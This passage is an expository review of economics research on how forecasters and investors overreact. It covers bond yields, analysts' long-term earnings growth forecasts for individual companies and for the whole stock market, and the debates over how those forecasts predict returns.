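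Two biases survived Eva and Winkler's tests. One is that individual forecasters who had been above the average in one survey tended to be too high in the next. Adjusting for this improved individual forecasts of every variable tested, by 1% to 21%. This bias resembles over-extremity, except that it is based on a forecaster's distance from her colleagues rather than from the usual forecast.

Correcting forecasts of the federal funds rate for the revision reduced the squared error by about 20%, but Eva and Winkler think this is mainly because rates fell for decades while forecasters kept expecting them to be higher. For the ten-year Treasury yield, correcting for revisions did not help, but subtracting the average past error reduced the squared error by almost 30%. Researchers studying interest-rate forecasts from these decades have to separate this constant bias from reactions to news.

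### Yields on long-term bonds

If investors care only about expected returns, a ten-year bond's yield is roughly the average short-term rate they expect over those ten years. Even a forecast of next quarter's ten-year yield is therefore partly a forecast of short-term rates over the following decade.

Suppose 80% of any deviation in the short-term rate remains a year later. When the rate rises by one percentage point, a two-year yield should rise by the average of 1 and 0.8, or 0.9 points. A ten-year yield should rise by about 0.45 points and a thirty-year yield by about 0.17. Investors who believe 90% remains will push these yields up by 0.95, 0.65 and 0.32 points. This mistake makes the two-year yield rise 6% too much, the ten-year yield 46% and the thirty-year yield 92%.

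In *Maturity Increasing Overreaction and Bond Market Puzzles*, d'Arienzo (2020) found that individual professionals overreact more to news when they forecast interest rates on longer-maturity bonds. The paper is about the bond's maturity rather than how far ahead the forecaster looks, so it isn't a direct test of the forecast horizon. But it uses people's stated forecasts, which are easier to interpret than evidence from prices.

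Bonaglia and colleagues studied how bonds performed after periods of high expected inflation. They calculated how much more longer bonds returned than a one-year bond, as a yearly average over the next two years, and controlled for the level and slope of the yield curve at the start. For each extra percentage point of expected inflation, this excess return was 0.4 points higher on three-year bonds, 0.9 points on five-year bonds and 3.3 points on bonds of six to ten years. Bonds had been too cheap when expected inflation was high, as they would be if investors had overestimated future inflation.

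Some of the increase with maturity occurs because a long bond's price moves more when its yield changes. A year after purchase, a three-year bond has two years left and gains about 2% if its yield falls by one point, while a five-year bond gains about 4%. Dividing each excess return by the years remaining gives implied yield falls of about 0.2 points for three- and five-year bonds and about 0.5 points for the longest group. The effect is still larger for the longest bonds, but the difference is much smaller than the one between 0.4 and 3.3.

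The same paper also tests the real return from holding a bond until it matures, but this test gives less independent support than it appears to. The return equals the yield minus actual inflation, which can be split into two parts, the yield minus expected inflation and the amount by which forecasters overestimated inflation. Once Bonaglia and colleagues control for the first part, they are mostly measuring the forecast error again. They find that out of each extra point of inflation forecasters expected over the next five years, about 0.8 points did not occur.

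### Why prices are weaker evidence than surveys

A bond yield reflects both investors' predictions and the compensation they want for risk, which changes over time. If the ten-year yield rises by 0.65 points instead of the 0.45 in the example above, investors may have exaggerated how long the higher rate will last, or they may want an extra 0.2 points for holding a long bond in uncertain times. The yield is the same in both cases, but a survey asks for people's forecasts directly, so a change in their appetite for risk should not affect their answers.

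Bonaglia and colleagues found that when expected average inflation rose by one point, yields on bonds of two years or more rose by 2.1 to 2.7 points, much more than the change in the inflation forecast could explain. They suggest that real interest rates may rise together with expected inflation, or that investors' beliefs may move more than the survey forecasts.

They also cite Giglio and Kelly (2018), who show that long-term rates vary too much relative to short-term ones to fit models with rational investors and changing risk premiums. This is stronger evidence than finding that long-term prices are volatile, because the test allows compensation for risk to change. But the test rules out a set of models and does not measure what anyone expected.

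Flynn, Meinert and Sastry (2026) argue in *Forecasting with Uncertain Persistence* that perfectly rational forecasters may underreact to news at short horizons and overreact at long ones, so this pattern in investors' beliefs might not show that they made a mistake. They also argue that this behavior could explain predictable bond yields and volatile long-horizon prices.

Surveys have a weakness too, because respondents don't have to act on their answers. Halperin and Mazlish find that changes in six-to-ten-year growth forecasts have little connection with later investment, which may mean the forecasts differ from the beliefs of the people who invest. Prices reflect decisions people made with real money, so evidence from both surveys and prices is more convincing than evidence from either alone.

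### Expected returns further ahead

In *Forward Return Expectations*, Gandhi, Gormsen and Lazarus (2026) asked whether the returns investors expect from the American stock market in a later period agree with the returns they expect when that period arrives, not whether investors predicted share prices correctly.

Suppose that in January an investor expects shares to return 3% over the next six months and 7% over the next year. She implicitly expects about 4% from July to December, which is her forward return expectation. If in July she expects only 3% for the rest of the year, her January expectation for those months was one point too high by her own later judgment. If such differences are predictable, she isn't using her information consistently. This test doesn't require knowing the correct expected return in either month, which economists can't measure well because returns are so noisy.

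Three surveys ask about more than one horizon: the Livingston survey of professional economists and forecasters, a survey of chief financial officers, and a survey of about 2,000 retail investors at Vanguard, the fund company. Gandhi and colleagues also inferred expectations from the prices of share options from 1990 to 2021. In each case they subtracted the return on safe government debt, then measured how much the later expectation rose for each one-point rise in the forward expectation. If investors were consistent, the later expectation would also rise by one point.

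| Source | Period of the forward expectation | Later expectation per point |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Six months, starting in six months | 0.67 |
| Livingston survey | Six months, starting in six months | 0.81 |
| CFO survey | Nine years, starting in one year | 0.35 |
| Vanguard survey | Nine years, starting in one year | 0.43 |

The forward expectations moved in the right direction but too far. They rose when share prices fell, because investors demanded or expected higher returns in bad times, but investors overestimated how long this would last. The opposite happened in good times. After prices fell, CFOs tended to lower their expectations for the next year and raise them too much for the nine years after it. A survey that asked only about the next year would have shown them extrapolating recent returns and missed the rise in their longer-term expectations.

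The CFOs and Vanguard investors, who looked years ahead, overshot by much more than the Livingston forecasters, who looked months ahead. This fits with overreaction that grows with the horizon, but the groups differ in expertise and the surveys cover different years. Gandhi and colleagues also had to approximate the later nine-year expectation as nine tenths of the following year's ten-year expectation. All four estimates compare one belief with another, so they don't measure how far either belief was from the returns investors earned.

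The options evidence is the least direct, because option prices mix expected returns with compensation for risk. Gandhi and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing two expectations from the same kind of price, so that much of the compensation cancels out. The remaining distortion depends on how much investors fear changes in expected returns, and it is probably small because those changes are only about a tenth as volatile as actual returns. Compensation for this risk could explain the result without any mistake by investors only if it varied a lot and rose sharply in bad times, and even then it would not explain why the surveys show the same pattern.

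## Analysts' long-term growth forecasts for individual companies

Stock analysts' forecasts can be compared with what happened at thousands of companies, whereas investors' beliefs in the surveys of expected returns were compared with their own later beliefs. Analysts at banks and brokerage firms each follow a small number of companies and publish forecasts for investors. Most are forecasts, in dollars, of earnings per share (a company's profit divided by its number of shares) for this year and next.

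Many analysts also publish a long-term growth forecast, or LTG. IBES, a database of analysts' forecasts, defines it as the expected yearly increase in operating earnings over the company's next full business cycle, a period of three to five years. Its LTG forecasts start in December 1981.

Suppose a company earned $1.00 a share last year. A forecast of $1.10 for next year can be checked within about twelve months. A long-term growth (LTG) forecast of 15% implies earnings of about $2.00 in five years, but it is a single rate with no year-by-year path or exact end date, and it can't be checked for years. Because LTG covers a whole business cycle, a company can have a high LTG while it is losing money.

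### Sorting companies by forecast

*Expectations and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (La Porta, 1996) used these forecasts to test whether investors misjudge growth. La Porta sorted companies by LTG and compared the later returns of those with the highest and lowest forecasts. If investors judged growth correctly, share prices would already reflect the forecasts, so the forecasts would not help to predict returns, apart from differences in risk. Between 1982 and 1991, the shares with the lowest forecasts returned about 20 percentage points a year more than those with the highest. La Porta concluded that expectations of growth were too extreme.

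In *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (2019), Bordalo, Gennaioli, La Porta and colleagues repeated the test on a much longer sample. Each December from 1981 to 2015, they ranked American listed companies by their average LTG and split them into ten groups, or deciles, of about 236 companies each. They then calculated the return over the following calendar year from investing the same amount in every company in a decile. IBES collects its forecasts in the middle of the month, so an investor could have formed these portfolios at the time.

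| | Lowest LTG decile | Highest LTG decile |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast of yearly earnings growth | 4% | 38% |
| Change in earnings per share over the previous three years | −8% | +56% |
| Average years on the stock market | 27.5 | 6.8 |
| Companies without positive earnings | 12% | 31% |
| Average return in the following year | 15% | 3% |

Before trading costs, a dollar grows to about $133 over 35 years at 15% a year, but to less than $3 at 3%. The gap between the two returns varied a lot from year to year, though, and its average is only about 2.2 times its standard error.

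The gap was about 14 points for portfolios formed up to 1997 and 12 points for later ones. Moving only the December 1998 portfolio into the earlier half changes the gaps to 9 and 16 points. High-LTG shares rose and fell sharply between 1998 and 2001, when investors first bought and then abandoned internet companies, so this one episode has a large influence on the estimate.

### The rise and fall of a high-growth portfolio

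In the typical high-LTG portfolio, earnings per share grew 56%, or about 16% a year, in the three years before analysts' forecasts placed the companies in the top decile. The companies' earnings announcements kept surprising investors, and their shares rose around the announcement dates. Analysts raised their LTG forecasts steeply over the same years.

By the sorting date, analysts expected these companies to grow 38% a year, but growth slowed. Earnings announcements began to disappoint, most of all in the first year, when the shares returned 3%. Analysts also cut their long-term growth forecasts most in that year. Three years after the sorting date, they still expected these companies to outgrow the lowest decile, but by much less than before.

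Over those three years, average earnings rose from 16 cents a share to 21 cents. Bordalo and colleagues report that the analysts' forecasts had implied 70 cents, but 16 cents growing at 38% a year would reach only about 42 cents. Some companies had forecasts far above the average, and compounding each company's growth separately may explain the difference. Even if the forecasts had implied only 42 cents, earnings rose by only about a fifth of the expected amount.

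These numbers don't all cover exactly the same companies, so the direction of each change is clearer than its size. The rise to $1.56, for example, excludes companies that were losing money at the start of the three years.

### The kernel of truth

Analysts did pick out companies that went on to grow faster. Over the five years after the sorting date, earnings in the decile with the highest forecasts grew by 11% a year on average, compared with 8% at all other companies. That decile also had more than its share of very fast-growing companies, and growth rates above 40% a year were the most over-represented.

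But analysts had forecast growth of 39% a year for the same companies. Bordalo and colleagues call this pattern a kernel of truth, meaning that people exaggerate a real difference. They compare it to a doctor who sees a positive test for a rare disease. The patient is now more likely to be ill, but the doctor forgets how rare the disease is and overestimates the chance. In the same way, a few years of fast growth might raise the probability that a company is the next Google from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, and the analyst behaves as if it were one in ten. (Those probabilities are invented.)

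The kernel of truth in these forecasts is fairly small. The average LTG of the other nine deciles was about 14%, so analysts expected the top decile to outgrow the rest by roughly 24 percentage points a year, but it outgrew them by only about 3. The true lead may have been smaller, because the growth figures include only companies with positive earnings at both the start and the end of the five years. By the end of the five years, 40% of top-decile companies had left the stock market. Some failed and others were bought.

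In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok found no persistence in companies' long-term earnings growth beyond chance. They concluded that IBES growth forecasts are too optimistic and add little predictive power.

Bordalo and colleagues compared each company's LTG shortly after one annual earnings announcement with its LTG shortly after the next. In the top decile of LTG, forecasts fell by 2.6 points on average, and they fell even for companies whose earnings had beaten the forecast. In the lowest decile, they rose by 0.6 points, including for companies that had done worse than expected. Analysts who simply extended recent trends would cut LTG only after disappointing earnings, so analysts seem to know that unusual growth fades. Some of the reversal would occur anyway, because ranking companies by their forecasts picks out the forecasts that happen to be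 too high that December.

If people exaggerate real information, they should overreact more when growth is persistent, because good news is then more informative about the future. Consistent with this, the return gap between the lowest and highest deciles was 11.5 points among companies with the most persistent earnings and 7.2 points among those with the least. This result is harder to reconcile with the laboratory evidence, because Afrouzi and colleagues found stronger overreaction when persistence was lower, both in their experiments and in share prices.

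The return gap is a different measure, however, because it reflects how wrong the share price was, and the same exaggeration moves a price further when investors expect growth to last. The persistence estimates are also rough. Bordalo and colleagues could not estimate the persistence of earnings for many high-LTG companies because the companies were too young, so they used the average for companies of similar age in the same industry. The result is probably not strong enough to overturn the experimental findings, but it means that studies of company forecasts disagree about which series people overreact to most.

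### Errors after a revision to LTG

The portfolios show that high forecasts prove too high, which is over-extremity. To test for over-revision, Bordalo and colleagues regressed forecast errors on forecast revisions. The error is a company's actual yearly earnings growth over the next three, four or five years minus its LTG, and the revision is the change in LTG over the past one, two or three years. These are the slopes, with standard errors in brackets:

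| LTG revision over the past | Growth over 3 years | Growth over 4 years | Growth over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −0.04 (0.07) | −0.13 (0.06) | −0.20 (0.05) |
| 2 years | −0.23 (0.06) | −0.27 (0.06) | −0.29 (0.05) |
| 3 years | −0.29 (0.06) | −0.28 (0.06) | −0.31 (0.04) |

If analysts had raised a company's long-term growth forecast by 10 percentage points over the past three years, its growth over the next five years fell short of the forecast by about 3 points a year more than if they had left the forecast unchanged. These are consensus forecasts, so individual analysts may well overreact more.

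The slopes in the first row become more negative as the growth period gets longer, and Bordalo and colleagues suggest that analysts may find distant growth harder to project. But LTG is a single number, so every column tests the same forecast, and the columns differ only in the length of the growth period. For three-year revisions, the slope hardly changes across columns. Although the table is good evidence that analysts revise LTG too much, it is weak evidence that they do so more at longer horizons.

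The team fitted their theory of diagnostic expectations to these slopes and to the behaviour of earnings, and estimated that analysts react to news about twice as strongly as they should.

### Underreaction in next year's earnings

A better test of the horizon compares LTG with forecasts of near-term earnings. Bouchaud, Krüger and colleagues (2019), in *Sticky Expectations and the Profitability Anomaly*, studied analysts who adjust too slowly to news. In their model, forecasts are sticky, meaning they move only part of the way when news arrives.

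If news justifies raising a forecast from $2.00 a share to $2.50, but the analyst raises it only to $2.40, her new forecast gives the old one a weight of one-fifth. Her error is 10 cents and her revision is 40 cents, so the slope of error on revision is 10/40, or +0.25. In general, if the old forecast has weight λ, the slope is λ/(1 − λ).

*Sticky Expectations and the Profitability Anomaly*, by Bouchaud and colleagues, found that analysts are on average too pessimistic about the future profits of highly profitable companies. The paper uses this to explain why the shares of these companies tend to earn high returns, since investors who share the analysts' pessimism would pay too little for them. An earlier version, *Sticky Expectations and Stock Market Anomalies* (Thesmar, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2016), found that analysts who cover more industries update their forecasts more slowly, as one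 would expect if they can't attend to everything. The later version also cites Abarbanell and Bernard (1992), who found that analysts underreact to past earnings.

Highly profitable companies and companies with high LTG forecasts are not the same group. Average return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' stake) was −7% in the highest LTG decile. Analysts could therefore be too pessimistic about one group and too optimistic about the other for reasons unrelated to the forecast horizon.

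Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, in their *Internet Appendix for “Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns”*, provide a comparison that mostly avoids this problem. They used revisions of LTG to predict errors in forecasts of the dollar level of earnings one, three and five years ahead, measured as a share of the company's sales:

| LTG revision over the past | Earnings 1 year ahead | Earnings 3 years ahead | Earnings 5 years ahead |
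|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.08 (0.06) | −0.32 (0.13) | −0.59 (0.14) |
| 2 years | 0.16 (0.03) | 0.13 (0.07) | −0.02 (0.08) |
| 3 years | 0.08 (0.02) | −0.07 (0.05) | −0.21 (0.09) |

When analysts have raised their long-term growth forecast for a company over the past three years, its earnings tend to beat their forecast for next year but fall short of their forecast for five years ahead. Analysts therefore seem to raise their near forecasts too little and their distant forecasts too much in response to the same good news. Halperin and Mazlish found the same switch from underreaction to overreaction in forecasts for whole economies.

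The sizes of these slopes are hard to compare across columns because errors in dollar earnings can grow larger over five years than over one. Differences in scale can't change a slope's sign, but the change of sign is clearer in some rows than in others. For two-year revisions, the slope is still positive at three years and close to zero at five. For one-year revisions, the underreaction at one year is within the margin of error.

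### Do analysts believe their forecasts?

Analysts have reasons to be optimistic in public. Their employers may want business from the companies they cover, and the analysts need access to those companies' managers. Economists usually attribute the general optimism of earnings forecasts to these incentives, and Bordalo and colleagues found that even forecasts for the lowest decile were somewhat too high.

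If analysts flattered every company equally, their forecasts would all be higher, but the slopes and the ranking would not change. Flattery could produce these results only if analysts flattered companies with good recent news more. That is plausible, since a fast-growing young company is likely to issue shares and need a bank to sell them.

Investors' behaviour is the best reply to the objection that analysts were only flattering companies. If investors had seen through the flattery, a high-LTG company's ordinary results would not have disappointed them. Bordalo and colleagues measured returns in the three days around each quarterly earnings announcement. High-LTG shares did well on those days in the years before the sorting date and badly afterwards, apparently because investors had expected more than the companies delivered. This doesn't prove that analysts were sincere, but it shows that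 people with money at stake made a similar mistake.

Investors probably didn't take the forecasts literally. Earnings that grow by 38% a year multiply by five in five years, while earnings that grow by 11% multiply by 1.7. Anyone who had valued the shares on 38% growth would have paid about three times too much, and a one-year return 12 points below the lowest decile's is a small correction by comparison. In the team's fitted model, the forecast for the top decile is 22.5%, well below the analysts' average. That is still high enough to produce a return gap of 8.6 points, compared with the actual 12, even though the team didn't use returns to fit the model.

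Analysts may also put little effort into long-term growth (LTG) forecasts, or pick round numbers that suit their stories about the companies, because they are rarely held accountable for them. An error in a forecast of next quarter's earnings is obvious within weeks, but few clients will look up a growth forecast from five years ago. Investors still seem to pay attention to LTG forecasts. *Analysts stock recommendations earnings growth and risk* cites Jung and colleagues (2012), who found that the market reacts more strongly to a changed recommendation when an LTG forecast comes with it.

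Carelessness alone would not explain why LTG rises after several years of fast growth, or why high LTG predicts disappointing earnings announcements. But it could explain why analysts don't correct their mistakes, and random errors in forecasts can by themselves make the slope on revisions negative. The results for LTG may therefore overstate how much the same analysts would overreact if their pay depended on accurate long-range forecasts. In that case, the overreaction would still be real, but low stakes would be one reason for it.

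### Could risk explain the return gap?

Low-LTG shares were much safer than high-LTG shares by the most common measure of risk, beta, so the gap in returns does not appear to be compensation for risk. Beta is the percentage by which a share tends to move when the whole market moves by 1%. It averaged 0.79 in the lowest LTG decile and 1.51 in the highest. High-LTG shares also did worse when the market fell.

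Economists often check whether a strategy earns more than well-known alternatives, such as buying shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounting value. Bordalo and colleagues found that buying shares with low long-term growth (LTG) forecasts and betting against those with high forecasts earned 1.16% a month after allowing for movements in the market. The return fell to 0.55% once they also allowed for company size and cheapness, and to 0.03% when they added profitability and investment.

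An investor who already bought cheap, profitable companies that invest little would have gained almost nothing from also using analysts' long-term growth forecasts (LTG). If these companies earn high returns because they are risky, risk may also explain the return gap between low- and high-LTG stocks. But the high returns could instead come from investors overrating glamorous rivals, in which case controlling for these traits removes the effect being tested. Bordalo and colleagues take the second view, though the regressions can't show which explanation is right.

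The gap also depends on small companies. It fell to 6.4 points, which is not statistically significant, when the team weighted companies by market value. The team attributes this to a few very large companies whose shares did well in the early 2000s, and still finds a gap of 9.5 points among the largest 30% of companies. Even so, mispricing is more plausible among small companies, because fewer investors study them and betting against their shares is expensive.

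Investors might also make rational mistakes by learning from prices. A share price can rise because the company's prospects have improved or because investors now accept a lower return. An analyst who can't tell which would raise her growth forecast a little in both cases, so high growth forecasts should go with low expected returns. Bordalo and colleagues used analysts' target prices to measure expected returns and found the opposite, a correlation of +0.23 between expected returns and long-term growth forecasts.

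These arguments about returns don't explain the forecast errors. Risk can explain a low share price, but not why a company earned 21 cents when analysts expected 42 or 70. The evidence that analysts overreact therefore comes mainly from earnings, and returns suggest that investors overreacted too.

### Companies with tiny or negative earnings

Earnings growth is hard to measure when a company starts with very low earnings or a loss. A rise from 2 cents to 20 cents a share is growth of 900%, and growth from a loss has no meaningful value. Since 31% of companies in the highest decile had no positive earnings, any study based on growth rates has to leave out a large part of the group that matters most.

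Bordalo and colleagues tried two other measures. The first replaces earnings with operating profit (revenue minus operating costs), which is positive for 97% of companies with negative earnings. By this measure, the highest decile grew by 10% a year, compared with the forecast of 39%, and the others grew by 6%. The comparison with the forecast isn't quite fair, because analysts were forecasting earnings, which usually vary more than operating profit.

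The second measure is the change in earnings over five years divided by initial sales, which can be calculated for every company. Earnings in the highest decile rose by 4.5% of initial sales, compared with 1% at other companies, while the forecasts implied 11%. The team calculated the 11% by growing each company's current earnings at its LTG for five years. If they did the same for loss-making companies, the calculation would have produced ever larger losses for businesses that analysts expected to recover. That mistake would lower the average forecast, so it can't explain why the forecasts look too optimistic.

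The error-on-revision slopes may overstate overreaction, because analysts may measure long-term growth from a company's normal earnings, whereas the researchers measured it from last year's. After an unusually good year, analysts may have raised their long-term growth forecasts for sound reasons, but growth counted from that year will look poor. When the researchers added current earnings per share to the regression, the slopes for five-year growth shrank from between −0.20 and −0.31 to between −0.14 and −0.18, and the slopes for three-year growth were no longer distinguishable from zero. Analysts still appear to revise too much, but controlling for current earnings removes between 30% and 46% of the measured effect at five years.

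## Long-term growth expectations for the whole stock market

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles*, found that analysts' mistakes about individual companies don't cancel out when their forecasts are averaged across the market. They combined analysts' long-term growth forecasts (LTG) for the companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, into a single monthly figure. After the figure rose, earnings tended to fall short of the forecasts. When it was high, shares tended to return less than usual over the next five years.

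### Building the index

For each company, the team took the median of the analysts' forecasts. They then averaged across companies, weighting each by its market value (its share price times its number of shares):

market LTG = sum of (company LTG × company market value) ÷ total market value

Suppose the market has two companies, one worth $300 billion with an LTG of 10% and one worth $100 billion with an LTG of 20%. Market LTG is 12.5%. If investors then double the price of the second company, market LTG rises to 14%, although no analyst has changed a forecast.

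Share prices enter the index through its weights, which is a weakness in a measure of beliefs. This probably matters little, because Nagel and Xu (2022) weighted the forecasts by companies' expected earnings instead, and the correlation between the two indexes is 0.95.

Market LTG averages 12.2%, with a standard deviation of about 1.65 percentage points. It moves slowly, whereas forecasts of next year's earnings growth can jump and reverse within a year or two.

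### Predicting returns and earnings

Bordalo and colleagues tested how well three forecasts of earnings growth, made between December 1981 and December 2015, predicted the market's later returns. These are the shares of the variation in returns that each forecast explains:

| Forecast of earnings growth | Return over 1 year | Return over 3 years | Return over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term (LTG) | 9% | 24% | 25% |
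| Next year | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| The year after next | 0% | 0% | 6% |

High LTG goes with low returns. The weak relationship between next year's forecast and five-year returns has the opposite sign.

The team also predicted five-year returns from the latest one-year change in LTG and its level a year earlier. An upward revision of one standard deviation predicted that an investor would have about 12% less money after five years. An earlier LTG one standard deviation above average predicted about 16% less. Together the two explain 31% of the variation in five-year returns. By my arithmetic from these figures, a typical prediction error would still leave the investor with about a quarter less, or nearly a third more, than predicted.

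The same two variables predict errors in the growth forecasts. The slope of the five-year error on the revision is −0.84 (standard error 0.15), which is strong evidence that analysts revise too much. The slope on the earlier level is −0.22 (standard error 0.14), which is weaker evidence that high forecasts are too high.

A one-standard-deviation upward revision goes with an error about half a standard deviation lower. The −0.84 can't be read as the share of each revision that was unwarranted, because LTG and the errors are in different units. The negative sign is still informative, because differences in what analysts know would push the slope for a median forecast upwards.

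### What moves the index

Bordalo and colleagues found that analysts raised market LTG when current earnings were well above their smoothed level five years earlier. Analysts also tended to lower LTG when it was already high. These two tendencies explain about 31% of the yearly changes in LTG. Some of the rest probably comes from news that hasn't yet reached company accounts, such as a new technology.

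The late 1990s fit this description. *Subjective beliefs, disagreement, and market return predictability* (Iachan and Riva, 2024) shows LTG in a similar index climbing for about a decade and peaking just before the internet bubble burst. Share prices were also very high relative to dividends in 1999 and 2000. Earnings growth then disappointed, returns over the following five years were poor, and analysts cut their forecasts quickly until about 2005.

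During the 2008 financial crisis, LTG and the price-dividend ratio both fell sharply, and high returns followed. Bordalo and colleagues think investors had become too gloomy about the distant future. Forecasts of next year's growth instead rose to a peak in 2009, presumably because earnings had collapsed and analysts expected them to recover. A forecast of fast growth from a very low base is a poor measure of optimism, which may be why these forecasts predict returns so badly.

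### From excessive optimism to low returns

The argument that overreaction causes these low returns has four steps:

1. Good news leads analysts to raise their long-term growth forecasts too far.
2. Investors hold similar beliefs.
3. Investors require the same return as before, so their higher growth forecasts push share prices up.
4. Earnings disappoint, investors lower their forecasts, and shares return less than usual.

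A small mistake about long-term growth can move prices a lot. In the standard approximation the team uses, the price-dividend ratio depends on expected dividend growth in every future year, and each year counts about 2% less than the one before. If investors expect dividends to grow one percentage point faster, the price rises by about 1% if they expect the faster growth to last only through next year, about 4.8% if they expect it to last five years, and about 9% if they expect it to last ten.

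The evidence that analysts overreact comes from their forecast errors. Nobody directly measured whether investors shared the analysts' beliefs, but stock returns provide indirect evidence that they did. Bordalo and colleagues used revisions and earlier forecasts to predict when earnings would fall short of forecasts, and returns were lower in the periods when they predicted a shortfall. The relationship was less than half as strong after they controlled for the price-dividend ratio, but it still held.

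In an earlier draft that they later revised, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) tested whether investors' beliefs could explain how much stock prices move. They calculated what the S&P 500 would be worth if investors believed analysts' forecasts and always required a return of about 8.5%. Yearly changes in this calculated price had a standard deviation of 14.6%, compared with 14.8% for the actual price. The standard deviation was only 0.7% for a price calculated from the dividends companies went on to pay.

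This match is impressive, but it depends on an assumption about how long investors expect the growth to last. The team applied LTG to years three to ten, although analysts' LTG forecasts cover only three to five years. If investors had expected unusual growth to fade after five years, the calculated price would have moved less.

Finally, the team examined why a high price-dividend ratio predicts low returns. They removed the part of each return that was correlated with later LTG revisions and forecast errors, then tested how well the ratio predicted the rest. Its coefficient shrank from −0.82 to −0.17 at five years, but only from −0.37 to −0.30 at one year. Disappointment about growth could therefore account for most of the ratio's predictive power over longer periods. However, if analysts cut their forecasts because share prices have fallen, this procedure would also remove price falls that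 had some other cause.

If optimism about the market inflates prices, the shares analysts are most optimistic about should lag the most afterwards. On average, shares with low long-term growth forecasts (LTG) beat those with high LTG by 5.5 percentage points a year over five years. The gap widens to an estimated 23.5 points when market LTG starts two standard deviations above its average.

High market LTG also predicts larger earnings disappointments at companies that are expensive, unprofitable or investing heavily. This supports the view that cheap, profitable companies that invest little earn high returns because investors overrate companies with the opposite traits. The theory doesn't explain the returns of small companies well, because they disappoint more than large ones after periods of optimism yet earn higher returns.

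### Could analysts infer growth from share prices?

As with individual companies, analysts might raise their growth forecasts when the market rises, even if it rose only because investors now accept a lower return. Later returns would then be low because investors had accepted a lower return, and earnings would fall short of the forecasts because analysts had raised them without any good news about growth.

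This explanation predicts both the low returns and the negative slope of −0.84, so the forecast errors can't distinguish it from the theory that excessive optimism drives prices. Bordalo and colleagues offer several other checks.

They first test whether LTG still predicts returns after controlling for the price-dividend ratio. Higher LTG still predicts lower five-year returns, with a coefficient of −0.24 and a standard error of 0.12. But the ratio alone explains 48% of the variation in returns, and adding LTG raises this to only 52%.

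Earnings growth still predicts revisions to analysts' long-term growth (LTG) forecasts after controlling for the price-dividend ratio, so analysts aren't relying only on prices. The ratio predicts revisions too, which could mean that analysts partly follow prices or that analysts and prices respond to the same news. In another test, the previous year's share returns did not predict revisions, but that test has only 76 observations.

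They also add three proxies that economists use for the return investors require, and LTG remains a strong predictor alongside each. In surveys, investors expect higher returns in good times, whereas this rival explanation requires them to expect lower ones. The evidence on forward return expectations is more mixed, because finance chiefs raised their expectations for later years after prices fell.

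The 1980s provide some further evidence that analysts did not derive their growth forecasts from share prices. Iachan and Riva show that LTG fell during the first nine years of their data while share prices rose relative to earnings. Had analysts relied on prices, they would have raised their forecasts.

Iachan and Riva are much less convinced that LTG predicts returns. They reproduced the original result, then controlled for the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, which compares share prices with average earnings over the previous ten years. Over the period Bordalo and colleagues studied, this changed the coefficient for five-year returns from −0.47 to a statistically insignificant 0.17. With data up to 2022, it went from −0.45 to 0.02.

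Bordalo and colleagues had also controlled for a price-earnings ratio, but theirs uses current earnings, so it can rise sharply in a recession when earnings collapse. That makes it a worse measure of whether shares are expensive.

But the control may be too strict. If optimism pushes up prices, controlling for prices removes part of the effect the test is meant to detect. Iachan and Riva reply that LTG explains only about 45% of the variation in the price-earnings ratio. If the ratio were just a noisy copy of LTG, it should predict returns worse than LTG does, but it predicts them better.

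That reply isn't decisive, because LTG is an imperfect measure of investors' beliefs. It comes from analysts and covers a vaguely defined period. Prices could reflect investors' beliefs more accurately, in which case they would predict returns better than LTG even if beliefs alone drove prices. The control therefore shows that LTG adds little to a forecast of returns that already uses prices, but not why prices were high.

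### Seven separate five-year periods

The study uses 409 monthly readings of LTG to predict five-year returns, but each return shares 59 of its 60 months with the next one. The years from December 1981 to December 2020 contain only seven five-year periods that don't overlap.

An index that explains 25% of the variation in returns has a correlation of 0.5 with them, ignoring the sign. Seven independent pairs of unrelated numbers would have a correlation at least that large about a quarter of the time. This calculation is too pessimistic because it leaves out changes in LTG within each period. In the earlier draft, Bordalo and colleagues simulated data in which LTG had no power to predict returns, and estimated that a five-year result as strong as theirs would occur less than 1% of the time.

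Simulations can't add more history, however, and the internet bubble and the 2008 crisis account for much of what happened in these decades. Bordalo and colleagues tried to address this with data on individual companies, and found that companies with predictable disappointments had lower returns even outside 1998–2002 and 2007–2009. But this test compares companies with one another after removing whatever affected all of them in a given year, so it supports the theory for individual shares but can't show that market LTG would have predicted the market without those episodes.

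More years of data have weakened the result somewhat. When Iachan and Riva extended the sample to 2022, LTG alone was no longer a statistically significant predictor of three-year returns, though it still predicted one-year and five-year returns. They also tested forecasts made from July 2007 onwards using only past data. LTG had some predictive power at short horizons, but they found no strong evidence that it improved on the price-earnings ratio.

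### The dispute over short-term forecasts

Other economists think short-term forecasts matter more. When the S&P 500's price is high relative to its earnings, investors must expect faster earnings growth, lower returns, or companies to pay out more of their earnings as dividends. In *Subjective Cash Flow and Discount Rate Expectations*, Delao and Myers (2021) measured how closely each expectation moved with the price-earnings ratio from 1976 to 2015. Forecasts of earnings growth over the next year accounted for 42% of the ratio's variation, and forecasts over the next two years accounted for 64%. Their estimates suggest that investors expect unusual growth to reverse fairly soon.

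Bordalo and colleagues object that this may reflect changes in earnings more than changes in share prices. Suppose a company usually earns $10 a share and its shares cost $150. A strike cuts earnings to $5 for one year, and investors, who know it's temporary, leave the price at $150. The price-earnings ratio doubles from 15 to 30, and analysts correctly forecast that earnings will double next year. The forecast explains the whole change in the ratio, but nobody has overreacted and the price hasn't moved.

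This is a good objection to using the price-earnings result as evidence about mispricing. It applies less to the rest of the paper, because Delao and Myers found similar results for the price-dividend ratio, and dividends usually fall much less than earnings in a bad year. From 2003 to 2015, one-year forecasts of dividend growth accounted for 39% of that ratio's variation, and two-year forecasts for 65%.

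In *Which Subjective Expectations Explain Asset Prices?*, De La O and Myers (2024) later found that errors in short-term forecasts of earnings growth and in long-term forecasts of inflation help to explain why stock returns are predictable, while errors in long-term forecasts of earnings growth do not. If investors expect too much inflation, a given forecast of earnings in dollars implies too little real growth, so shares are underpriced and later returns are high.

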